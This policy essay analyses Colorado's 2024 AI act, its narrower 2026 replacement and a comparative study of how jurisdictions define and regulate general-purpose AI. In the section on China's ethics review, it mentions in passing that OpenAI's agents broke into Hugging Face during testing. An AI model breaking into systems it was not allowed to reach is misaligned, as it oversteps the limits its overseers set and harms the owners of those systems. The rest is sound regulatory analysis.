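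The act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme, the annual assessment and a public statement about their systems, but only if they used the system for purposes its developer had disclosed to them. A small landlord who bought a dedicated tenant-screening tool could have qualified. A landlord who used a chatbot that nobody had offered for screening would probably have had to assess it herself, using only the information reasonably available to her.

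The chatbot company would have had duties too. Its duty of care covered only intended and contracted uses, so it could have argued that tenant screening was neither. But it also had to describe "reasonably foreseeable uses" to deployers, and tenant screening could be foreseeable even if the company disclaimed it.

The act also treated someone as a developer if they deliberately changed an AI system in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. Typing one request probably doesn't change the chatbot. But the landlord might have become a developer if she built a custom version that marked down anyone without five years of local rental history, since this could disadvantage recent immigrants. Even then, she would have had to write a developer's documentation only if she supplied the tool to others. The test depended on a change's effect, so it could cover small changes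 that the EU's one-third rule on computation misses.

### From signing to replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024. In a letter to legislators, he objected that it regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent, and asked them to improve it before it took effect. In 2025 they failed to agree on changes and instead postponed the start date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

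Federal pressure grew in December 2025, when an executive order by President Trump criticised the "patchwork" of state AI laws and gave Colorado's as an example, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). In April 2026 xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to challenge the act, as Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the act over the summer while its replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

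Polis signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws in the state Senate, said the first "was pretty aggressive" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)).

The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 its duties do not yet apply. On a literal reading, the old act's duties have applied since 30 June, when they were due to begin, because the new act repeals the old one only from 1 January and contains no clause postponing those duties. Morrison Foerster (2026), however, concluded that the old act would not take effect. The question makes little practical difference, because only the attorney general can enforce the old duties, and Mills reported in October that enforcement was still suspended.

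The start date could still change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's case might delay it. Davis Polk says the start depends on the attorney general finishing his rules in time, although the act sets a deadline for the rules without making its own start conditional on his meeting it.

### The old and new definitions

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
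|---|---|---|
| Technology | Machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs | Technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about someone |
| Influence on the decision | Assists it and is capable of altering the outcome | Is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| Fields | Education, work, finance, housing, health care, insurance, essential government services, legal services | The same, without legal services |
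| General chatbots | Excluded if a policy bans discriminatory or harmful content, unless they are a substantial factor | Excluded if not marketed or intended for consequential decisions and if a policy bans that use |
| Substantial modification | Creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination | Materially changes the system's use |
| Deployers' main duties | Reasonable care, risk programme, annual assessment, notice, reasons, correction, appeal | Notice, explanation within 30 days of a bad outcome, correction, human review where commercially reasonable |

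The new act defines the technology more broadly in one respect, because software no longer has to infer anything to qualify. Even a simple points formula for scoring tenants could count. But its test of influence is narrower, since it requires an output to have actually affected the result, while the old act also covered outputs that could have changed it.

The two acts therefore treat the landlord's possible requests differently.

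| What she asks the chatbot to do | 2024 act | 2026 act, if the chatbot exclusion does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the five best applicants | Covered | Covered if its choice affects who gets the flat |
| Summarise each application before she chooses | Covered if she relies on the summary | Generally not covered, unless the summary contains an influential score, recommendation or other inference |
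| Translate a reference letter | Arguably covered | Probably not covered |
| Write rejection letters after she has chosen | Not covered | Not covered |

The new chatbot exclusion could exempt even the first request from the act. It applies if the technology is "not contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for consequential decisions, and if the acceptable-use policy forbids that use. It is unclear whether "a person" includes the landlord. She intends to use the chatbot to choose a tenant, so on a literal reading she loses the exclusion. The act elsewhere uses "by the developer" when only the developer's plans matter, which supports this reading.

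The supplier's lawyers would reply that the exclusion would then be nearly useless, like the old list, because the exclusion would end whenever anyone deliberately used a chatbot for such a decision. If they are right, the landlord could break the supplier's terms and still have no duties under the act, and her applicants would have no right to know about the chatbot.

Either way, the supplier faces less legal risk than before. It must provide documentation only for systems that it or its contracts present as suitable for consequential decisions. State discrimination law still applies to the landlord, but the new act makes a developer liable in a discrimination case only if she used the system as the developer intended. In return, the act voids contract clauses in which one company agrees to pay for another's discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) says this change requires immediate review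 of contracts with AI suppliers.

#### Deciding what counts as influence

The attorney general has to define "materially influence" in terms a business can apply. His August draft offered two standards, both with a presumption of influence that businesses could rebut. According to Seyfarth, one trigger for the presumption was an output that constrained the available choices. The next factor was how independent the human judgement was, for example whether the person had authority to reach a different decision. The law blog Byte Back (2026) judged that the second standard would make it easier to argue that a tool was out of scope.

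If the landlord interviewed only the chatbot's top five, its list would have constrained her choices. If she read all 40 applications herself before considering the list, she would have a better case for rebutting the presumption. As in New York, an applicant would rarely know which she had done.

### The argument for a narrower law

#### Broad definitions catch low-risk software

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argues that even the 2026 definitions are broader than those in California, Connecticut and the EU's data protection law, and that the draft rules could cover much ordinary business activity. The translated reference letter shows how this could happen under the 2024 act. The translation is AI-generated content about a person, it helps the landlord decide, and a mistake in it could keep someone from getting a flat. A dedicated translation program might have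 been exempt as a narrow procedural tool, but a general chatbot has no narrow purpose that would qualify it for the exemption.

The best argument against a narrower scope is that the decision matters more than the software. A spreadsheet formula that wrongly rejects 500 tenants does more harm than an advanced model that writes limericks, and the old act regulated the formula more strictly. Legislators could have excluded translation alone, but the 2026 act also excludes plain summaries. A landlord therefore has no duties under the act if a chatbot's summary omits the steady job that would have got an applicant the flat.

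#### Uniform duties fit no sector well

Federal credit law already requires lenders in the United States to explain refusals, schools have procedures for correcting student records, and hospitals have their own privacy rules. A single set of AI duties can duplicate these requirements. Colorado's legislators partly accepted this point in 2026. They let some federal credit notices and school procedures satisfy the new act, and exempted most health-care organisations from most of it, except when they use AI for employment decisions. They also found that explanations may need to vary by field, and told the attorney general to take this into account.

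Wang and colleagues, who generally favour regulating uses rather than models, give the best reply. They argue that hiring, credit-scoring and tenant-screening tools raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, which gives regulators a coherent basis for common rules, and they cite Colorado's 2024 act as an example. A rejected tenant and a rejected borrower, for instance, both benefit from learning that the tool used the wrong address for them.

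The argument works better for some duties than for others. Notice and correction make sense in almost any field, but a useful test of a tenant-screening tool would be little help in evaluating software that schedules surgery. The 2024 act allowed for some differences between fields. For example, a deployer could refuse an appeal if the delay might endanger the person's life.

#### Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms

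An impact assessment costs much the same whether a business makes ten decisions or ten thousand. If one cost $5,000 a year, a landlord who filled ten vacancies would pay $500 for each, while a company that filled 10,000 would pay 50 cents for each. These figures are illustrative, and reliable ones are scarce. Crenshaw (2026) complained in the Chamber's October *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general had published no quantitative analysis of what the new rules would cost businesses.

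The 2024 act answered this objection with relief for small deployers, which would have helped those using ready-made tools most and those repurposing chatbots least. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*, the 2026 act has no exemption by size, and it also applies to non-profits. Legislators helped small firms by dropping the most expensive duties for everyone rather than by narrowing the act's scope. A landlord can give advance notice with a prominent public statement, so a small firm's remaining costs come mostly from explaining and reviewing refusals.

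#### Regulators are spread too thin

The new act itself supports this claim. It gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the financial year to June 2027, based on 0.4 of a full-time post, or about two days of work a week for a law that covers seven fields. The act applies for only half of that year, but the department also had to write the rules. Crenshaw reports that the department plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust.

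New York City's experience with a law covering a single use suggests that a narrower law might not be better enforced. A broad law also helps a small enforcement office, because one investigation can deal with a supplier whose software screens both tenants and job applicants. Enforcers mainly lack money, which legislators could provide without changing the law's definitions.

Cutting deployers' duties may have made the shortage worse. The 2024 act required deployers to report discrimination they discovered and let the attorney general demand their impact assessments. The new act requires neither reports nor assessments, so the department will depend more on complaints. But tenants should find it easier to complain than New York's jobseekers do, because landlords who comply with the act will explain the software's role in a refusal.

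#### Breadth invites delay and repeal

A law that covers eight fields gives companies in each of them a reason to oppose it. If they succeed, the law protects no one, however good its definitions are. Colorado tenants will have waited more than two and a half years from the first signing before any duty is enforced, and a modest law on tenant screening might have helped them sooner.

This is the most practical argument for narrow scope, but a law can last without being useful. New York City's law has lasted since 2021 with little visible compliance. A demanding first law may also have helped Colorado's legislators pass the second. Companies facing a June start date had a strong reason to accept lighter duties in exchange for certainty.

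### Was the breadth to blame?

Critics of the 2024 act objected to its broad scope, its potential burdens on businesses and uncertainty about compliance, according to Byte Back. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to wider worries about overregulation, which it says led to a bipartisan committee whose report recommended the changes. It cites the federal campaign against state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own rules. The EU agreement can hardly have started the process, since it came in May 2026, the same month Polis signed the new act.

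Legislators' choices about what to keep are better evidence of whether breadth was the old act's main problem than critics' statements are. They removed the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, which Davis Polk counts among the old act's most controversial parts, but kept seven of the eight fields. Mondaq notes that they also removed exemptions for some federally regulated organisations, and Morrison Foerster says the new act "retains broad applicability". If breadth had been the main problem, the obvious solution would have been to keep the duties and limit them to fields such as hiring and housing.

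Legislators did narrow the scope in other ways, by tightening the test of influence, giving general chatbots a stronger exclusion and leaving health-care organisations with few duties. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new act as shifting focus from the technology to its real-world results. This is too generous, because the old act's coverage already depended on a system's role in a decision and, unlike the new act, the old one required companies to take care to avoid discriminatory results.

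The content of the duties therefore seems to have caused most of the retreat, while the law's breadth increased the number of companies that objected. An annual assessment for tenant-screening software alone would have upset landlords and a few suppliers. The same assessment in eight fields also affected banks, hospitals, universities and most large employers. Federal pressure is harder to attribute to the law's breadth, since the executive order targeted state AI laws in general.

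Cutting the duties has not ended the opposition. In October, technology companies, banks and others asked the attorney general to reconsider his rules, citing conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules. Zweifel-Keegan's comparison with California suggests that legislators could narrow the law further. California's rules, which start on the same day, apply only to businesses above certain sizes, and only if software makes a significant decision without real human involvement. They would not cover a landlord who knew how to interpret the chatbot's list, read the applications herself and was free to choose someone else.

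## How other jurisdictions define general-purpose AI

Colorado's legislators spent two years arguing over which AI systems their law should cover. Many other governments have written rules on general-purpose AI without defining it. Schwab and colleagues compared the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Japan, the UK, Kenya and Peru, none of which is home to a developer of the most advanced models. Their findings help show whether the problems in individual cases are common.

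Researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, national strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 and found 101 documents that deal specifically with general-purpose AI. From these they extracted 382 provisions in four areas: assessing serious risks, testing models or systems, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded 205 absences, where a completed search found nothing in one of these areas. A language model did much of the first extraction, but researchers checked every entry against the original, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

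The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions to cover different regions and kinds of economy, and partly by which languages they could read. The counts therefore apply only to these twenty and are not worldwide estimates.

### Finding out whether a rule applies

Suppose a company licenses a model, builds a general chatbot on it and sells the chatbot in all twenty jurisdictions. Its lawyers would probably start with the definitions to find out which rules apply. Seventeen of the jurisdictions have a total of 52 definitions, while Peru, South Africa and Switzerland have none.

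Of the jurisdictions compared here, only the EU and South Korea use numerical thresholds or let an authority designate a model. Lawyers there can ask the developer how much computation a model's training took and check whether an authority has designated it. A model may still meet the EU's compute threshold but not South Korea's, which is higher.

The other fifteen rely on a written description, a type of content, or both. Lawyers have to compare the product with the wording, without a number to settle disagreements. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments could agree on a common threshold but have no comparable way to align laws whose scope depends on a description. This is a little too pessimistic, since governments often copy one another's wording, though their courts may interpret it differently.

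Over two-thirds of the definitions leave out generality, the ability to perform many different tasks. More than half use the term "generative AI", and only eight use "general-purpose AI". Singapore's non-binding framework for generative AI defines its scope by type of output alone. It covers a small program that only designs wallpaper but could exclude a large model that sorts documents, detects fraud and ranks job applicants, because that model creates no new content. The chatbot company's product is clearly covered because it generates text. Most of today's powerful general models do too, so for now these definitions are more likely to include trivial tools than to miss important models.

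The company may find it harder to tell whether a duty falls on it or on its supplier. Only the EU separates models from systems in binding law, and just four definitions describe a system in the EU's sense, meaning a finished product such as the chatbot. About half describe a model. Several others use the word "system" but list properties of a model, or refer only to "AI" or "technology". The company could read such a definition and conclude that the duties fall on the developer, while the developer concludes that they fall on whoever runs the service.

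Of the 101 documents, 58% contain rules on general-purpose AI without defining it. Only five of the twenty binding documents define it: the EU's AI Act, Korea's act and its decree, an Australian online safety standard and a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts. Definitions are more common in the other 81 documents, where they have less legal effect, and 37 of those include one.

Without a definition, the lawyers have to look at the company's business and its customers. If a bank buys the chatbot, a financial regulator's guidance may apply simply because the regulator already supervises the bank. The company would then learn about the guidance from the bank, which needs paperwork to satisfy the regulator.

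### Few binding duties for developers

The mapping also shows that binding duties on the companies that build general-purpose models are rare in three of the four areas.

| Area | Provisions in the twenty jurisdictions | Binding duties on those who build the models |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing serious risks | At least one in sixteen jurisdictions | EU and Korea |
| Testing models or systems | 136, of which six are binding | EU and Korea |
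| Reporting serious incidents | 27, with no domestic duty in ten jurisdictions | EU only |

Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. In their detailed findings, they also count Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act as such a requirement, and the table follows those findings.

Elsewhere, duties mostly fall on public authorities, or on organisations that use AI or distribute what it produces. Public authorities bear the duty in 46% of the provisions on risk assessment. The UK's twelve binding provisions are all in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. India requires online intermediaries, such as social networks, to report certain offences. Korea requires developers of the most advanced models to manage the models' risks, but its only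 provision on reporting serious AI incidents is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, which would not cover the failure of such a model in a hospital.

Of the 127 prohibitions in the dataset, 90 forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. For example, the EU bans a use when it forbids building facial recognition databases by scraping images, while guidance in New South Wales limits a capability, a system's ability to copy itself. A developer can test for a capability before release, but an authority can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. More than half of the prohibitions include no way to detect a breach.

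A quarter of the documents cover a single sector, such as finance, health or elections. Only four of their provisions call for evaluation of a general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable.

These governments have good reason to focus on users and sectors, because they cannot license or tax developers based abroad. Schwab and colleagues see this as a different design, not a failed attempt to copy the EU. Some countries may also expect to benefit from European rules. An expert who reviewed the Swiss findings said Switzerland has no rules of its own because it relies on the AI Act's effects outside the EU.

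It is unclear how much protection this provides. The researchers cite the view that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to European customers. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice change the model itself, so every country benefits. Both can be true, because a Swiss company might get a safer model but not the documents it needs to check how its own product treats job applicants.

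The EU leads the table partly because the researchers based their framework on the AI Act and work by the OECD and the G7. A country that controls AI through liability or professional licensing would therefore appear to have done very little. But the choice of framework does not explain the lack of duties on developers. The pattern remained when the researchers removed twelve documents that were in the sample only because they defined generative AI. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would add binding duties for developers, but none had passed by the end of July.

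### China's test of whether a service is public

Schwab and colleagues left out China because it has developers of the most advanced models. China's main rules on generative AI, the 2023 interim measures, depend on who receives the service. Article 2, translated in ETO AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The measures do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

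Regulators narrowed the measures during drafting. According to PwC (2023), the draft applied to anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public, directly or indirectly. The final text dropped "develops" and covers only direct services.

The measures apply if a Chinese retailer puts a chatbot on its website to advise jobseekers, but not if its staff use the same chatbot in-house to rank job applicants. They therefore do not help an applicant rejected because of the ranking, although it may matter far more to her than the advice. The scope of the exemption for in-house use is also uncertain. *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, warns that a broad reading of use by the "domestic public" could blur it. A retailer that let thousands of independent franchisees use its chatbot might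 be a hard case.

Outsiders can see whether a service is open to the public much more easily than they can find out how much weight a recruiter gave to a score. China also publishes lists of services that have filed with the regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, counts 1,245 filed services by the end of October. Another 955 apps or functions that run on a filed model had registered with local offices. Each app must show users which model it uses and the model's filing number, so a customer can often trace a product to its model.

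But the filing system only covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, so a chatbot's absence from the lists could mean that it didn't need to be filed or that its provider failed to file it. A missing audit in New York is ambiguous in the same way.

#### Rules that go beyond the public test

In China, some companies that served only other businesses already had duties in 2023. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a Chinese law firm's overview (解, 任 and 周, 2026), explains that the rules on synthetic content from January 2023 also apply to "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. They must file their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion.

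Measures on ethics review, published in April 2026, depart further from the public test. They apply to research and development in China that may pose ethical risks, for example to health or public order, even if the public never uses the result. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, companies doing such work must set up an ethics committee. A project leader submits a plan, a risk assessment and an emergency plan, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. Government-appointed experts then re-examine projects on an official list. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) gives the example of systems that merge humans with machines and significantly affect people's behaviour, mental state or health.

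These measures could cover a model like the one OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face, while the 2023 measures would exempt it. However, the company's own committee carries out the first review, and staff must recognise that a project may pose ethical risks before they apply. The review also serves political purposes. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the earlier draft, describes it as a check that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

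Another set of Chinese measures, in force since 15 July 2026, also applies only to services offered to the public but adds duties for AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers must assess safety before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They may not offer virtual partners or family members to children.

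These measures exclude customer service, work assistants and tools that answer factual questions if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. A general chatbot might help a user with a spreadsheet and also console him every night for a month. Calling it a work assistant should not be enough to exclude it, because the exclusion depends on what the service does. Either way, its supplier would have to comply with the 2023 measures, because the new ones add to them. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links tougher enforcement this year to such sector-specific rules and to requirements to label AI-generated content.

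### When a law needs no definition of AI

The missing definitions do not show that most of these laws have gaps. A Brazilian electoral resolution, for example, applies to people who distribute synthetic campaign material, so it covers someone who posts a fake video of a candidate whether or not a general-purpose model made it. The fifteen binding documents without a definition also appear to include the EU's Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act and can rely on that Act's definitions.

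By design, the dataset excludes most technology-neutral law, meaning law that applies to conduct or harm regardless of the tools involved. It includes such a law only if the text names a harm specific to general-purpose AI, such as voice cloning, and extends the law's rules to AI-generated material or conduct. Ordinary laws on discrimination, negligence and fraud are therefore missing. South Africa, for example, has no provisions in the dataset, but this does not mean an employer there may use a chatbot to discriminate.

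Rules can also have more force than their legal form suggests. Schwab and colleagues recorded the written law and did not observe whether companies complied or authorities acted, but their interviews and expert reviews turned up several examples. A Japanese interviewee said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. In Chile, industry at first resisted the consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

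Technology-neutral law works best when someone has suffered a recognisable harm and the person responsible is within the court's jurisdiction. It avoids much of the argument over scope that weakened New York's hiring law, because an employer cannot escape a discrimination claim by saying that a score was only a minor factor. Data protection law also applied to private Grok images of real people that the Online Safety Act did not cover.

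It is much less useful for prevention. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Criminal law would punish the attacker, and the victims might sue the developer, but neither criminal law nor the risk of a lawsuit necessarily requires the developer to test the model first or to tell a regulator what it finds. The dataset contains only one prohibition about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Military and national-security law, which the researchers also excluded, may contain others, but it is unlikely to give a civilian regulator a routine right to see test results.

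Whether a law needs to define general-purpose AI therefore depends on the duty it imposes. Brazil's electoral rule needs no definition because the fake video itself shows that the rule applies. But a law that requires developers to test a model before release needs one, because a developer has to know it is covered before anyone has used the model or been harmed.
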